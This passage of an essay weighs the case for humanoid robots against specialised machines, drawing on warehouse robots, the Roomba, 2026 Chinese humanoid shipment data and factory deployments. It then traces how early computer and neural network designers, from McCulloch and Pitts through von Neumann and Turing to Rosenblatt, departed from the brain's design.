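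The machine does the traveling, which is easy on wheels if the floor is flat, and the person does the picking, which requires sight and dexterity. A humanoid robot that replaced the whole worker would have to be good at both.

Devol had imagined something similar, so the idea of changing the surroundings to suit the robot is about as old as the industrial robot. The main example in his patent is a warehouse, where the machine runs on tracks past a row of pallets and loads cartons onto a conveyor belt leading to a truck. The machine can't see the cartons, so he put magnetic patterns on the pallets and cartons for it to read.

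Robots of this general kind are now common. Manufacturers shipped almost 250,000 service robots for professional use in 2025, including 117,000 for transport and logistics, according to the International Federation of Robotics (2026). The transport and logistics category covers many machines besides those that carry shelves.

### The Roomba

Homes are harder to rearrange, because people have to live in them. The first household robot to sell in large numbers was the Roomba, a vacuum cleaner that the American company iRobot introduced in 2002. Experts in the 1950s had expected robots to be cleaning floors about thirty years earlier. The Roomba is a disc on wheels, low enough to drive under a sofa.

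A person vacuuming a room looks at it, moves the chairs and works across the floor in strips. The early Roombas had no map of the room. They drove until they hit something, then turned and set off in another direction, and they sometimes spiralled or followed walls. Downward-facing sensors stopped them from falling down stairs. This method was inefficient because the robot crossed some patches many times before it reached others, but the extra time mattered little because nobody had to stand there while it worked.

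The Roomba does only part of a human cleaner's job. It can't climb stairs or dust a shelf, and its owners learn to pick up socks and cables before it starts. Like warehouse operators, they adapt the space to the machine, but only as far as they can tolerate, and they don't remove the stairs.

In December 2025 iRobot, the maker of the Roomba, filed for bankruptcy, and the Chinese manufacturer that built its robots agreed to take it over. iRobot had lost customers mainly to Chinese competitors, whose robot vacuums are also low machines on wheels. Amazon had dropped a plan to buy the company in 2024 after European regulators objected, and debts and import tariffs added to its difficulties. None of these problems came from the shape of its robots, so the bankruptcy does not show that small specialised household robots have no future. It might have if customers had replaced their Roombas with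 a humanoid robot that could push an ordinary vacuum cleaner.

### Baxter, a partial exception

Some factories did buy a robot that looked a bit like a person. Brooks, who had co-founded iRobot, started Rethink Robotics in 2008. Its first product, Baxter, had two arms, a screen that showed a pair of eyes, and a pedestal instead of legs. Its next robot, Sawyer, had only one arm. Brooks says that Rethink sold thousands of the two models, and he counts both as humanoids, though in his 2021 essay he calls them robot arms. Baxter fits the usual meaning of "humanoid" fairly well from the waist up, but Sawyer hardly fits it at all.

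Industrial arms normally work inside cages, because an arm that can't feel a collision will keep pushing when it hits a person. Baxter and Sawyer were meant to work next to people, and their human features were meant to help with that. A worker could teach Sawyer a job by taking hold of its arm and moving it. Baxter's eyes turned towards where it was about to reach, which gave people nearby some warning.

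Brooks calls Rethink's robots the first safe robots that didn't need a cage. The Danish company Universal Robots has a competing claim, since it was already selling single, faceless robot arms for use beside people when Rethink was founded. Working safely near people depends on sensing and limiting force. A face may help but isn't necessary.

Rethink wanted a humanlike robot, but it chose the same kinds of hands as everyone else. It sold Baxter and Sawyer with a choice of suction cups or a two-fingered gripper with a built-in camera. Rethink closed in 2018, but that is weak evidence against two-armed robots, just as iRobot's bankruptcy is weak evidence against disc-shaped ones.

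Thousands of robots is a respectable number for a new company but a tiny one for the industry. Factories used a record 5 million industrial robots in 2025, more than twice as many as seven years earlier, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026). They installed more than 600,000 in 2025, 59% of them in China, and the federation expects 655,000 installations in 2026 and 806,000 in 2029.

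The federation's definition of an industrial robot requires a reprogrammable, multipurpose "manipulator" that moves along at least three axes. It neither mentions nor rules out the human form, so the total alone can't show which shape is most common. Sales of humanoid robots for industrial and professional use came to about 7,000 in 2025, according to a Bulgarian summary of the federation's figures, Таралеж's *Пет милиона робота вече работят във фабрики по целия свят* (2026). That is a little over one for every hundred industrial robots installed.

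These numbers measure robots' success in places that owners could arrange to suit a machine. They are weaker evidence about kitchens, building sites and hospital wards, where robots of any shape are still rare.

### What happened to Asimov's cost argument

In *The Caves of Steel*, Dr Gerrigel argued that robot brains were expensive, so a farmer should buy one robot to run all the farm's machines. He was right about the price for some time, and in 1961 a computer cost too much even for a $25,000 industrial robot. But Unimate's makers worked out how little control the job needed and paid for only that much, instead of building one clever machine to operate the others.

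Then computers became cheap. In about 1978, Scheinman carried a robot arm and a case containing its control computer into a Stanford classroom, impressing Brooks and the other students. Engelberger's company sold a larger version of the arm as the PUMA, the first commercial robot with a programming language. Microprocessors, which put a computer's central processor on a single chip, had gone on sale in 1971, and simple ones eventually cost less than a dollar. Manufacturers could now put a controller in every washing machine, car engine and vacuum cleaner, so these machines didn't need a robot to work their controls.

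Even farms, Gerrigel's example, have adopted specialized automatic machines. Many tractors steer themselves by satellite, and since the 1990s dairy farmers have been able to buy milking machines that find the cow's teats and attach themselves.

Only simple controllers became cheap. The chip in a tractor can't do other farm jobs such as milking, whereas the brain of Gerrigel's robot could run any machine on the farm. But even an expensive general-purpose brain wouldn't support his argument if it were software. Its developers would pay to create it once and could then copy it into every machine, and each extra copy would cost only as much as the computer that ran it.

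Somebody still has to design a new machine for each job, which is the cost Devol complained about. A design that costs $1 million adds $10 to the price of each machine if the maker sells 100,000 of them, and $10,000 if it sells 100. Almost every home has floors, so the maker of a floor-cleaning robot can sell enough to recover the design cost, but the maker of a robot that only changes duvet covers probably can't. For the many small jobs around a house, one general-purpose robot might well be cheaper than dozens of specialised ones, which is close to what Gerrigel concluded. That robot could have any shape that can do the jobs.

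Gerrigel's claim that robots should fit human tools also holds up, within limits. Factory and warehouse owners have repeatedly changed the surroundings to suit the robots instead, because a single owner controls the floor, shelves and packaging and can change them all at once. The claim holds up much better in an old building full of stairs and door handles, where people still need to use everything.

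His remaining premise, that the human body is the best general-purpose form, has barely been tested. Neither Unimate nor the Roomba had to be good at everything. Unimate could learn many jobs, but each robot stayed bolted in place and did a single job for months at a time, and the Roomba only cleaned floors.

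## The return of the humanoid robot, 2021–2026

Walking humanoid robots are about fifty years old. Waseda University in Tokyo built WABOT-1 in the early 1970s. Honda started work on two-legged walking in the late 1980s and unveiled ASIMO in 2000. Boston Dynamics, which had spent years on four-legged robots, introduced Atlas in 2013. Brooks, who tells this history, built humanoids at MIT from 1992. For most of those fifty years, hardly anybody tried to sell a walking robot as a worker.

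That changed after August 2021, when Elon Musk announced that Tesla would build a humanoid. A dancer in a bodysuit stood in for it on stage. Tesla now calls the robot Optimus, and Musk has said it could bring in $30 trillion of revenue. Figure, a Californian start-up, followed in 2022. In China, AgiBot started in 2023, and Unitree, an older company known for its robot dogs, launched a humanoid called the G1 in 2024. The Chinese companies sell far more robots. Unitree alone shipped over 5,500 humanoids in 2025, according to Xinhua's *IPO, athletic feats and mass deployment show China's robot momentum* (2026). Its shares began trading in August 2026.

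### One body for every workplace

The makers' older argument, a version of Asimov's point about tools, is that workplaces suit the human body, so a robot with that body can use them as they are. Figure's chief executive presents it as a choice between millions of kinds of robot, each with its own task, and one humanoid that does millions of tasks.

Such a robot would spare its owner from rearranging the workplace and its maker from designing a new machine for each job. Both advantages depend on the robot's hands, because if it can load a machine but can't free a jammed part, somebody has to redesign the job or stand nearby to help. Brooks says the makers accept this, and that humanlike dexterity is the whole point of building humanoids. The argument is weaker for legs, since most factory floors are flat.

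### Learning from video of people

The newer argument is about how robots learn. Language models learn from text that people have already written, but robots have no comparable store of recorded experience. City News Service's *New Labor Clocks In*, an analyst's account of humanoids in Chinese factories, estimates that a general-purpose robot model needs tens of millions of hours of recordings from real robots, but only about 500,000 usable hours exist worldwide.

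Most of these recordings come from teleoperation, in which a person steers a robot through a task, often with a virtual-reality headset, while a computer saves the camera images and the commands sent to the motors. Benjie Holson, a roboticist who works with Brooks, describes people repeating a 10-to-30-second activity hundreds of times. A network then learns to predict the commands from the images. This works for folding towels, but each hour of data takes a person at least an hour to record. Ten million hours would take 5,000 people a year of full-time work, and each of them would need a robot to steer.

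Filming people at work is much cheaper. The trouble is that a video contains no motor commands, so the learning system has to fill them in. One way to do it goes roughly like this:

1. Software estimates the three-dimensional position of the person's wrist and finger joints in each frame.
2. It converts each human pose into a robot pose that puts the robot's hand in the same place, with the fingers arranged the same way.
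3. The change from one robot pose to the next stands in for the missing command.
4. A network learns to predict these substitute commands from the images. It then trains on a smaller set of recordings from the real robot, which corrects some of the errors.

The robot's shape matters in the second step. Suppose a woman's upper arm and forearm are each 30 centimetres long and her wrist is 50 centimetres from her shoulder. By the law of cosines, her elbow makes an angle of about 113 degrees. A robot whose arm segments are each 35 centimetres long needs an angle of about 91 degrees to put its wrist in the same spot. The correction is small and easy to calculate. Cameras in the robot's head would also record the task from much the same position as the woman's eyes. Figure makes both points when it says that its robots' "perspectives and kinematics mirror our own".

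Learning from video of people is a stronger reason to give robots humanlike hands than humanlike arms. An arm with no elbow, like Unimate's, could match a person's 50-centimetre reach by extending. But a video of a woman turning a key between her thumb and finger is not much use to a robot with a suction cup. Learning from video is also a reason to mount a camera at head height, but not to build legs unless the robot is learning to walk. These reasons could disappear if robots ever do enough work to supply their own data.

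Tesla has moved from teleoperation towards video, according to press reports that Brooks cites. Its workers wear helmets and backpacks with five cameras while they fold T-shirts or pick things up. City News Service's *Robots, No Longer Just Dancing Gimmicks, Penetrate Factory Floors* describes an app from ManiFormer, a company in Shanghai, through which factory workers take on jobs recording their own movements.

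Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at Berkeley, doubts that ordinary video is enough. In Scientific American's *Why Humanoid Robots Still Can't Survive in the Real World*, he says that pictures of people don't reveal their detailed motions and that converting two dimensions to three is very hard. Tesla's extra cameras should help with depth, but they can't record force, and a hand closing around a ripe tomato looks much like one closing around a snooker ball.

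### Shipments in the first half of 2026

Estimates of humanoid robot shipments in the first half of 2026 range from about 19,000 to nearly 25,000. The highest, from the market research firm IDC, is up 432% on a year earlier, according to IT之家's *IDC：今年上半年全球人形机器人出货近 2.5 万台同比增长 432.1%* (2026). Counterpoint Research counted over 22,000, according to The Standard's *Global humanoid robot shipments surge 300pc in H1, led by Agibot* (2026). Yu's *Humanoid robot shipments top 22,000 in 1H26 as industrial use gains ground* (2026), published by the Taiwanese outlet DIGITIMES, also puts the total above 22,000, though this may not be a separate count. Global Times reports that a third firm, Smart Analytics Global, estimates AgiBot shipped 8,400 robots, or 44% of the market, which implies a total of about 19,000.

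The firms also disagree about individual makers. Yeniçağ reports IDC's figures for them in *Robotlar iş gücünü sarmaya hazırlanıyor. Yüzde 432 arttı* (2026). The last column below shows what remains after subtracting the two largest makers.

| Research firm | Total | AgiBot | Unitree | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDC | nearly 25,000 | 8,600 | 5,000 | about 11,400 |
| Counterpoint Research | over 22,000 | 9,700 | over 7,000 | roughly 5,500 |
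| Smart Analytics Global | about 19,000 | 8,400 | 5,900 | about 4,800 |

IDC has the highest total despite having the lowest figure for Unitree, because it counts about twice as many robots from other manufacturers as the other research firms do. The most likely reason is that the firms define "humanoid" differently. The definition makes a large difference for Leju, a Chinese maker. Leju sold 577 of its full-size Kuavo robots in 2025, along with 3,988 of a small educational humanoid called Aelos and 91 of another model, according to the document for its planned stock listing (2026). Counting all three models would make its total eight times as large as counting only the Kuavo.

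IDC's breakdown is also a little odd. The ten makers on its list add up to about 17,300 robots, with Figure last at "dozens". If these are the top ten, no other company shipped more than Figure, and it would take nearly eighty such companies to account for the remaining 7,700 or so robots. China has more than 140 humanoid makers, so this is possible, but the list may leave out some kinds of robot. Tesla isn't on it, perhaps because robots that a company keeps for its own factories don't count as shipments.

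The research firms do agree that China dominates. Chinese companies made over 95% of the robots in IDC's count, and Chinese customers bought 77.9% of them, according to TechNode's *China accounts for 77.9% of global humanoid robot shipments in H1* (2026).

Most of these robots don't do factory work. According to IDC, 69% of the shipments went to research and education, performances and displays, and government data-collection centres. That leaves fewer than 8,000 for factories, warehouses, shops, tourist sites and homes combined. The International Federation of Robotics' forecast for 2026 works out to about 330,000 new industrial robots in factories every half-year. Even if all the remaining humanoids had gone to factories, there would be one for about every 42 new industrial robots.

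The data-collection centres exist to produce training data for other robots. They buy humanoids because they expect them to be useful later, so their purchases are weak evidence that humanoids are useful now. Entertainment is real demand, but the human shape is part of the show, as it was for Elektro in 1939. A company can profit from these customers. Unitree made a net profit of 387 million yuan in the first nine months of 2026, according to Global Times (2026), while Scientific American describes its humanoids as mostly serving research and demonstrations. Unitree's founder, Wang Xingxing, expects commercial services to adopt robots faster than factories or households.

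Still, the share of shipments going to uses other than research, display and data collection has nearly doubled, reaching 16.2% in 2025. The city of Shanghai wants 8,000 humanoids on its production lines by 2028. IDC expects worldwide shipments of over 750,000 in 2030, close to the number of industrial robots factories now install in a year. It has just raised that forecast by half, so the figure is quite uncertain.

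### The Kuavo robots at ZhaoFeng

ZhaoFeng Mechanical, which makes wheel-hub bearings for cars, has 15 of Leju's Kuavo humanoid robots at 15 workstations, mostly loading and unloading parts. The robots handle more than ten types of part, with holes between 80 and 120 millimetres across. At first their hands couldn't hold the parts steadily, and the robots needed about 15,000 practice grasps. City News Service reports a success rate above 98%.

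A Kuavo takes 35 to 40 seconds to load a part. A skilled worker takes about 15, and a fixed robot arm can take as little as 10. In an hour, the Kuavo loads about 96 parts, the worker 240 and the arm up to 360. The Kuavo would have to run for 20 hours to match a worker's eight-hour shift. At a 2% failure rate, it would also fail about twice an hour, so all 15 robots running together would have a failure roughly every two minutes. Somebody has to deal with these failures unless the robots can recover by themselves.

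The robots haven't run much, either. After a year they had operated for about 1,000 hours and loaded 60,000 parts between them. That is 67 hours per robot and one part a minute, noticeably slower than the quoted cycle. (If the 1,000 hours are per robot instead, each one loaded only four parts an hour.) A skilled worker could load 60,000 parts in 250 hours, or a little over six weeks. In volume, this is closer to a long trial than to the routine deployment City News Service describes.

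A machine this slow could still appeal to small and medium-sized manufacturers, which often switch products. Fixed arms are fast when the job stays the same, but they can't simply carry on after the tools change, so people at these companies still do most of the loading. The relevant comparison for them is therefore the worker's 15 seconds, not the fixed arm's speed. Some of these companies also expect to have trouble finding workers.

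Our Today's *Chinese humanoid robots deployed on assembly lines for precision tasks* gives a retraining time of 4 hours for AgiBot's G2, which tests products on an assembly line. If setting up a fixed arm for a new part took 16 hours, a hypothetical figure, the arm would start 12 hours after the humanoid. It would then gain 27.5 seconds on every part and catch up after about 1,570 parts, so the humanoid would finish shorter runs first.

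ZhaoFeng can also use hours when the line would otherwise be idle. Letting the robots calibrate their positions overnight could add two or three hours of production a day on one line of 26 to 28 workstations. Leju gets data in return. According to City News Service, a model trained only in simulation scores 30 to 60, and recordings from training grounds raise the score to about 80. Only data from a working line, with its oil stains and changing light, takes the success rate above 98%.

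These advantages come from cameras and from software that can learn a new part quickly. An ordinary robot arm can have both, so none of the advantages requires a human shape. At a factory that makes car headlights, the Shanghai company JAKA cut the time its robot arm took to handle a box from 105 seconds to 28 within a month. The humanoid's remaining advantage is that it has two arms at about the right height, so it fits a station built for a person.

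No independent source has confirmed the ZhaoFeng figures. Staff at Leju's stand at a Shanghai fair in July told the trade reporter for Leitech (2026) that the success rate was 94.3%. The robots may have improved since then, or the two figures may measure different things. ZhaoFeng is a customer with a stake in the industry, because it hopes to sell parts to robot makers. It signed a cooperation agreement with a robotics company in October 2025, according to its stock exchange filing, and by April 2026 it was sending out samples of the screws that drive humanoid joints, according to the record of an investor meeting. Leju is more cautious in its listing document than its staff were at the fair. There it puts most of the industry's orders in research, commercial services and data collection, and describes factory use as still at an early stage.

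Other factories report similar results, which are also self-reported. Xiaomi's humanoid fits nuts in the company's car plant. According to TechNode's *Xiaomi updates progress on humanoid robots in auto factory* (2026), its success rate rose from 90.2% to 98% in four months, one percentage point below that of human workers. The earlier run had a cycle time of 76 seconds (Christa, *Humanoid Robotics Leap to 98 Percent Success Rate in Assembly*). AgiBot tested eight robots around the clock on a tablet production line for six days in June 2026. Shanghai Municipal Government's *Humanoid robots to see 'large-scale deployment'* (2026) reports that they placed objects to within a millimetre.

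In July 2025 the car-parts maker Fulin publicly broadcast three hours of an AgiBot A2-W, a two-armed robot on wheels, carrying boxes of up to 15 kilograms. It moved more than 800 boxes without a mistake, or about one every 13 seconds, according to China Securities Journal (2025). The newspaper still described humanoids in factories as interns whose output was too low. Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai-made robots become full-time factory workers* (2025) reports that Fulin then bought nearly 100 A2-Ws. That purchase, worth tens of millions of yuan, is better evidence of the robot's usefulness than its success rate.

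### Brooks on touch

Brooks thinks humanoid makers are training their robots on the wrong data. In September 2025 he wrote that the first profitable deployment of humanoids with even minimal dexterity was more than ten years away. He has a stake in the matter, because his company sells wheeled warehouse robots and investors have asked him why he bothers when humanoids are coming.

His main evidence is the human sense of touch. A hand has about 17,000 pressure receptors in its hairless skin, with around 1,000 at each fingertip. Different receptors respond to different things, such as a steady press or the faint vibration of an object starting to slip. In a film from Roland Johansson's laboratory at Umeå University, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. With her fingertips anaesthetised, she drops matches and takes about four times as long.

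Brooks also argues that learning from huge amounts of data worked for speech, images and text because engineers had already worked out what to record. Telephone companies had studied which parts of a sound people need to understand speech, cameras kept the layout of a scene, and writing had broken language into symbols. Nobody has a comparable way to record touch, store it and play it back, and more recordings won't help if they don't contain the necessary information.

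The match experiment is weaker evidence than it looks, as one reader pointed out under Brooks's post, because the woman had relied on touch all her life and suddenly lost it. A machine that never had touch might learn to do the same job from other signals, such as the current in its motors. Another reader noted that sceptics had wrongly said a machine couldn't master language from text alone. Brooks replied that he doesn't object to other sensors, only to the claim that ordinary video is enough. This makes his position easier to defend, but it also means that a robot could succeed without humanlike touch and still not prove him wrong.

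Some researchers are trying to collect the data he wants. At MIT, Pulkit Agrawal's group fixed a robot hand to a glove, about 10 centimetres from the wearer's hand. The wearer moves the robot's fingers by moving their own and feels some of the force at the joints, while sensors on the robot hand record what it touches.

Commercial developments in 2026 partly support Brooks's diagnosis. City News Service reports that investment in complete robots and joints has fallen as money moves towards dexterous hands, touch sensors and robot models. AgiBot's G2, which combines vision with force control, reportedly succeeded in more than 99.9% of operations on an assembly line, taking 18 to 20 seconds for each. Robot arms from Flexiv, another Chinese company, use force sensing to fit memory cards in a Shanghai factory. Manufacturers therefore seem to be adding what Brooks said was missing, though this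 may count against his timetable.

It's hard to say whether anyone has already met his ten-year test. Picking up bearings by the hole takes little dexterity, and City News Service lists return on investment among the things that still have to improve. Leju lost about 70 million yuan in 2025 and doesn't expect a profit before 2028, although a maker's losses don't show whether its customers save money. Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, called useful humanoids "a few-years-away problem" in March 2025, and Unitree's Wang was still optimistic in September 2026, saying that new AI models might get past the main obstacles within a year or two.

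### Falls

Brooks's other objection is that walking robots can hurt people. A person's legs are springy, and their tendons store energy from one step and return it in the next. Current humanoids are stiff and keep their balance with powerful motors. When one starts to tip, the motors quickly put a lot of energy into the legs, which lets the robot recover if its feet are on the ground to push against. If it falls anyway, that energy can swing the legs into whatever is nearby.

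Small humanoids are fairly safe to stand next to, but the danger grows quickly with size. Doubling a robot's height while keeping its proportions and materials also doubles its width and depth, so its mass increases eightfold. A 15-kilogram robot would become a 120-kilogram one, and a leg swinging at the same speed would carry eight times the energy. The energy of a fall would increase sixteenfold, because eight times the weight drops from twice the height. Lighter materials can save some weight, but a leg's strength depends on its cross-section, which increases only fourfold, so the legs may need to be thicker as well.

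Brooks advises people to stay at least three metres from a full-size walking robot. He doesn't expect regulators to approve such robots for spaces shared with people until someone designs a safer way for them to walk. This is a problem for the makers, who chose the human shape so that the robots could share those spaces. If a company has to keep people out of an area, it can use a machine of any shape there.

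A reply under Brooks's post, apparently from someone at Agility Robotics, accepted part of his argument. Agility makes Digit, a two-legged robot that carries warehouse containers. The writer said that work was under way to extend industrial safety standards to humanoids, that fencing robots off is normal practice in the meantime, and that 24 months was a conservative estimate for a robot that could safely leave its enclosure. Brooks replied that he doubted that timeline, which ends in late 2027. City News Service described robots working alongside people at Shanghai's industrial fair in September 2026, but a demonstration at a fair doesn't establish that a robot is safe to walk next to all day.

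### Wheels, and the word "humanoid"

A wide wheeled base removes most of the danger, since the robot doesn't topple when it loses power. Brooks predicts that in fifteen years there will be plenty of "humanoid robots", but they will look like neither people nor today's models. He expects them to have one, two or three arms, and wheels instead of feet. Many will have two-fingered grippers or suction cups, and some will have cameras in their hands, or near the crotch to watch the floor. People will still call them humanoids, he says, much as "flying car" has come to mean an electric helicopter that never drives on a road.

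The first part of this prediction has already happened, as Brooks noted when he wrote it, though three-armed humanoids have not become common. China Securities Journal calls the wheeled A2-W a humanoid. JAKA launched what City News Service calls a "heavy-duty wheeled humanoid" in September 2026, and IDC's list includes Galbot and Astribot, which are best known for two-armed robots on wheels. The name is reasonable because these machines still have a roughly human upper body.

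The wheeled models keep arms and hands at human height, which the makers' two arguments support, and drop the legs, which a flat factory floor doesn't require. They also make the shipment figures harder to interpret, because they are counted as "humanoids". If wheeled robots take over the factory jobs, that count will keep rising even if legs turn out to be useless there.

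## The first computers and neural networks as models of the brain

Some robot makers replaced legs with wheels because wheels are simpler and work just as well on a flat floor. The designers of the first electronic computers departed from the brain's design for similar reasons, although they first described their machines in terms of neurons. They took their idea of a neuron from Warren McCulloch, a neuropsychiatrist, and Walter Pitts, a young mathematician.

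### Neurons as logic

*A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity* (McCulloch and Pitts, 1943) treated a neuron as something that either fires or stays silent. In this model, time advances in steps, each as long as the delay at a synapse, the junction between two neurons. A neuron fires if the number of excitatory inputs active one step earlier exceeds its threshold, but a single active inhibitory input stops it from firing.

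Suppose a neuron has two excitatory inputs, A and B, and a threshold of 1.

| A | B | Active inputs | More than 1? | Neuron |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| silent | silent | 0 | no | silent |
| fires | silent | 1 | no | silent |
| silent | fires | 1 | no | silent |
| fires | fires | 2 | yes | fires |

The neuron fires only if A and B both fired, so it computes "and". With a threshold of 0, it would compute "or". If B were inhibitory and the threshold were 0, it would compute "A and not B". McCulloch and Pitts proved that networks of these neurons can compute any combination of "and", "or" and "not", as long as no neuron has to fire without being stimulated. Networks with loops can also store information, because activity can keep circulating in them.

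They used the theory to reproduce an illusion. If something cold touches the skin for a moment, a person feels heat, but if it stays there the person feels only cold. In their network, a "cold" neuron fires when the skin's cold receptor has been active for two steps in a row. A "heat" neuron fires when the cold receptor was active three steps ago but not two steps ago. A touch that lasts one step therefore triggers only the heat neuron. (The network isn't quite faithful to the illusion, since by the same rule the heat neuron also fires after a long cold touch ends.)

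The example shows that a network of simple neurons could produce the illusion, but not that people have this network. McCulloch and Pitts pointed out that many different networks produce the same behaviour, so nobody can deduce the wiring from the behaviour alone. They also assumed that connections never change, and they dealt with learning by replacing each changeable connection with a loop of fixed neurons. They called such networks fictitious and denied that their equivalence to networks with changeable connections was a factual explanation of learning.

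The historian Matthew Cobb concludes that nervous systems are not wired that way. The proofs still hold, because they are about idealised neurons, but it means the theory was a poor guide to real ones. The theory turned out to be more useful to people designing computers.

### Von Neumann's computer

In 1945 the mathematician John von Neumann was a consultant on the EDVAC, a computer that engineers at the University of Pennsylvania were planning. In *First Draft of a Report on the EDVAC*, von Neumann (1945) compared the machine's control, arithmetic and memory to the neurons that connect the senses to the muscles, and its input and output to sensory and motor neurons. The machine would use vacuum tubes, but he drew its circuits with McCulloch and Pitts's neurons so that he could work out the logic before settling the electronics.

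In von Neumann's circuit for adding binary numbers, three neurons each receive the two digits in a column and the carry from the previous column. He defined a neuron's threshold as the smallest number of active inputs that makes it fire, and these three have thresholds of 1, 2 and 3. The circuit carries a 1 if the threshold-2 neuron fires. It writes a 1 if the threshold-3 neuron fires, or if the threshold-1 neuron fires and the threshold-2 neuron doesn't. If both digits and the carry are 1, all three neurons fire, so the circuit writes 1 and carries 1, giving 11, which is three in binary.

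The computer was otherwise mostly unlike a brain. A central clock kept all its components in step, whereas von Neumann presumed that the nervous system has no such clock. He also wanted to treat the memory as a single organ, separate from the part that did arithmetic. He knew that a loop of neurons could store digits, but building such a loop for a 30-digit binary number would take 30 to 60 vacuum tubes just to delay pulses, which simpler devices could do.

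He also decided that the machine should never do two things at once if this would need many more components. Earlier machines did many steps at once because their relays were slow. He estimated that a multiplication done one step at a time took 1,000 to 1,500 steps. With relays taking 10 milliseconds a step, that would be 10 to 15 seconds. A vacuum tube could react in a microsecond, so the same multiplication would take about a millisecond, roughly the response time of one human neuron. The machine would therefore be fast enough even if it worked through a number one digit at a time, and having fewer tubes would make it more reliable.

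Von Neumann used the same kind of reasoning that led factories to choose two-fingered grippers. He kept the idealised neuron where it helped him design a circuit, and dropped the brain's arrangement where his components made another one cheaper. Most later computers followed his general plan of a memory separate from a processor that carries out instructions in sequence.

### Von Neumann's comparison

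Von Neumann returned to the subject in lectures he was still writing when he died in 1957. His estimates for the components were roughly as follows.

| | Neuron | Artificial component |
|---|---|---|
| Time before it can respond normally again | about a hundredth of a second | a millionth to a ten-millionth of a second |
| Power | about a billionth of a watt | 5 to 10 watts for a vacuum tube, 0.1 watts for a transistor |
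| Space | about a ten-millionth of a cubic centimetre | 10 to 100 cubic centimetres |

The artificial components were 10,000 to 100,000 times faster than neurons, but 100 million to a billion neurons fitted into the space of one component. The brain could therefore perform about 10,000 times as many basic actions per second as a machine of the same volume. Von Neumann concluded that an efficient brain would do many things at once, while an efficient computer would do fewer things in quick succession. He added that the two arrangements are not always interchangeable, because some steps need the results of earlier ones.

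He found a second difference in how brains represent numbers. A stronger stimulus makes a sensory neuron fire more often, usually between 50 and 200 times a second, which allows a precision of only two or three decimal digits. Computers at the time worked with ten or twelve. But the brain's system tolerates errors well. If a neuron that should fire 100 times in a second misses a pulse, the value drops only to 99. In binary, 100 is 1100100, and losing the first 1 turns it into 36.

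Small errors grow in a long calculation because later steps amplify them. A machine as imprecise as the brain couldn't stay accurate through thousands of successive arithmetic steps, so von Neumann inferred that the brain must use methods with fewer steps in a row.

He was less sure whether the brain is digital. He thought it had "a prima facie digital character", since a pulse is either there or not, but he also described chemical and mechanical processes that vary continuously. According to *Von Neumann on the brain* (2015), the philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland later summarised him as concluding that the brain is "a massively parallel analog machine". Their summary captures his point that the brain does many things at once, but "analog" is a stronger claim than he made.

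### Turing's machine without a body

Alan Turing considered copying both the body and the brain in *Intelligent Machinery*, a 1948 report for Britain's National Physical Laboratory, where he had been designing a computer. He was encouraged that engineers could already imitate small parts of a man, with a microphone for the ear and a television camera for the eye. One way to build a thinking machine, he wrote, would be to replace every part of a man with machinery. The result would have cameras, microphones, loudspeakers, wheels, mechanical hands and an electronic brain.

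Turing thought this was probably the sure way to produce a thinking machine, but far too slow and impractical. The machine would be enormous, even if its brain stayed in one place and controlled the body from a distance. To find things out for itself, it would have to roam the countryside, where it would seriously endanger the public. Even then, it would have no experience of food, sex or sport.

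Better engineering could solve the problem of size and perhaps that of danger, though Brooks still advises people to stay three metres from a full-size walking robot. It would not answer the last objection, because a robot can have hands and eyes where a human has them and still never be hungry. Copying the human body plan doesn't by itself supply human experience.

Turing also saw little point in copying nerves. Engineers could build fairly accurate electrical models of them, he wrote, but this would be like building cars that walked on legs when wheels already worked. Ordinary electronic circuits could already transmit and store information, which he considered the essential properties of nerves. Nerves were smaller, lasted longer and used less power, but he thought the much greater speed of electronics might outweigh these advantages. He still expected to learn something from how the brain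 develops. He compared an infant's cortex to an unorganised machine that training could organise, and he described networks of randomly connected logic units that might learn in this way.

He therefore proposed a brain with almost no body, able at most to see, hear and speak. He suggested it could play games such as chess and poker, learn languages, translate, or work on cryptography and mathematics. Games and cryptography suited it best because they require little contact with the world. A chess machine, for example, needs only to recognise positions on a special board and announce its moves. Mathematics would also be suitable, except for the branches that rely on diagrams. Learning a language would be the most impressive because it is the most human of these activities, but he thought it depended too much on senses and movement to be feasible.

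The list has held up well. A computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, while the humanoid robots at ZhaoFeng still take more than twice as long as a person to load a bearing. But Turing underestimated how much language a machine could learn without a body. He did not foresee that people would put trillions of words into a form computers could read. Those people had bodies, however, so a language model benefits indirectly from human senses and movement.

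Two years later, Turing (1950) limited his test of machine intelligence to digital computers. One reason was that biologists might someday grow a person from a single skin cell, which would be a remarkable feat but would hardly count as building a thinking machine. He also saw little point in dressing a machine in artificial flesh to make it seem more human. Old Rossum copied the human body down to the appendix, but that resemblance would have contributed little to the question of whether machines can think.

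### The perceptron

A person has to choose every connection in a McCulloch–Pitts network. Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory, wanted a model that could start with partly random connections and learn. In *The Perceptron* (1958), he asked how a nervous system stores information and how that information affects recognition and behaviour. He used probability theory instead of logic because scientists knew the brain's general organisation but not its exact wiring.

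In the machine that he built, 400 light sensors formed a crude eye. Random wires connected them to a layer of "association units", and adjustable weights connected these to the units that gave the answer. Rosenblatt considered several learning rules. The version that became standard changes the weights only after a mistake:

- If the answer unit should have fired but didn't, increase the weight of every active input.
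- If it fired but shouldn't have, decrease the weight of every active input.

For example, a unit can learn "and" this way. Suppose it fires if its total exceeds 1.5, its weights for A and B start at 2 and 0, and each correction is 1.

| Active inputs | Total | Fires? | Should it? | Weights afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | yes | no | 1 and 0 |
| A and B | 1 | no | yes | 2 and 1 |
| A | 2 | yes | no | 1 and 1 |
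| A and B | 2 | yes | yes | 1 and 1 |
| B | 1 | no | no | 1 and 1 |

After three corrections the unit gives the right answer every time. The rule always finds weights that solve the problem, if any exist, after a finite number of mistakes.

The public claims were much grander. In a July 1958 demonstration, a large IBM computer simulating a perceptron learned to tell cards marked on the left from cards marked on the right after about 50 attempts. The New York Times reported that the Navy, which was paying for the work, expected the machine eventually to walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence, although sorting cards did not justify such expectations. The custom-built machine followed, and Lehigh University's *Principles of Neurodynamics* describes it as identifying images accurately, though these were simple shapes.

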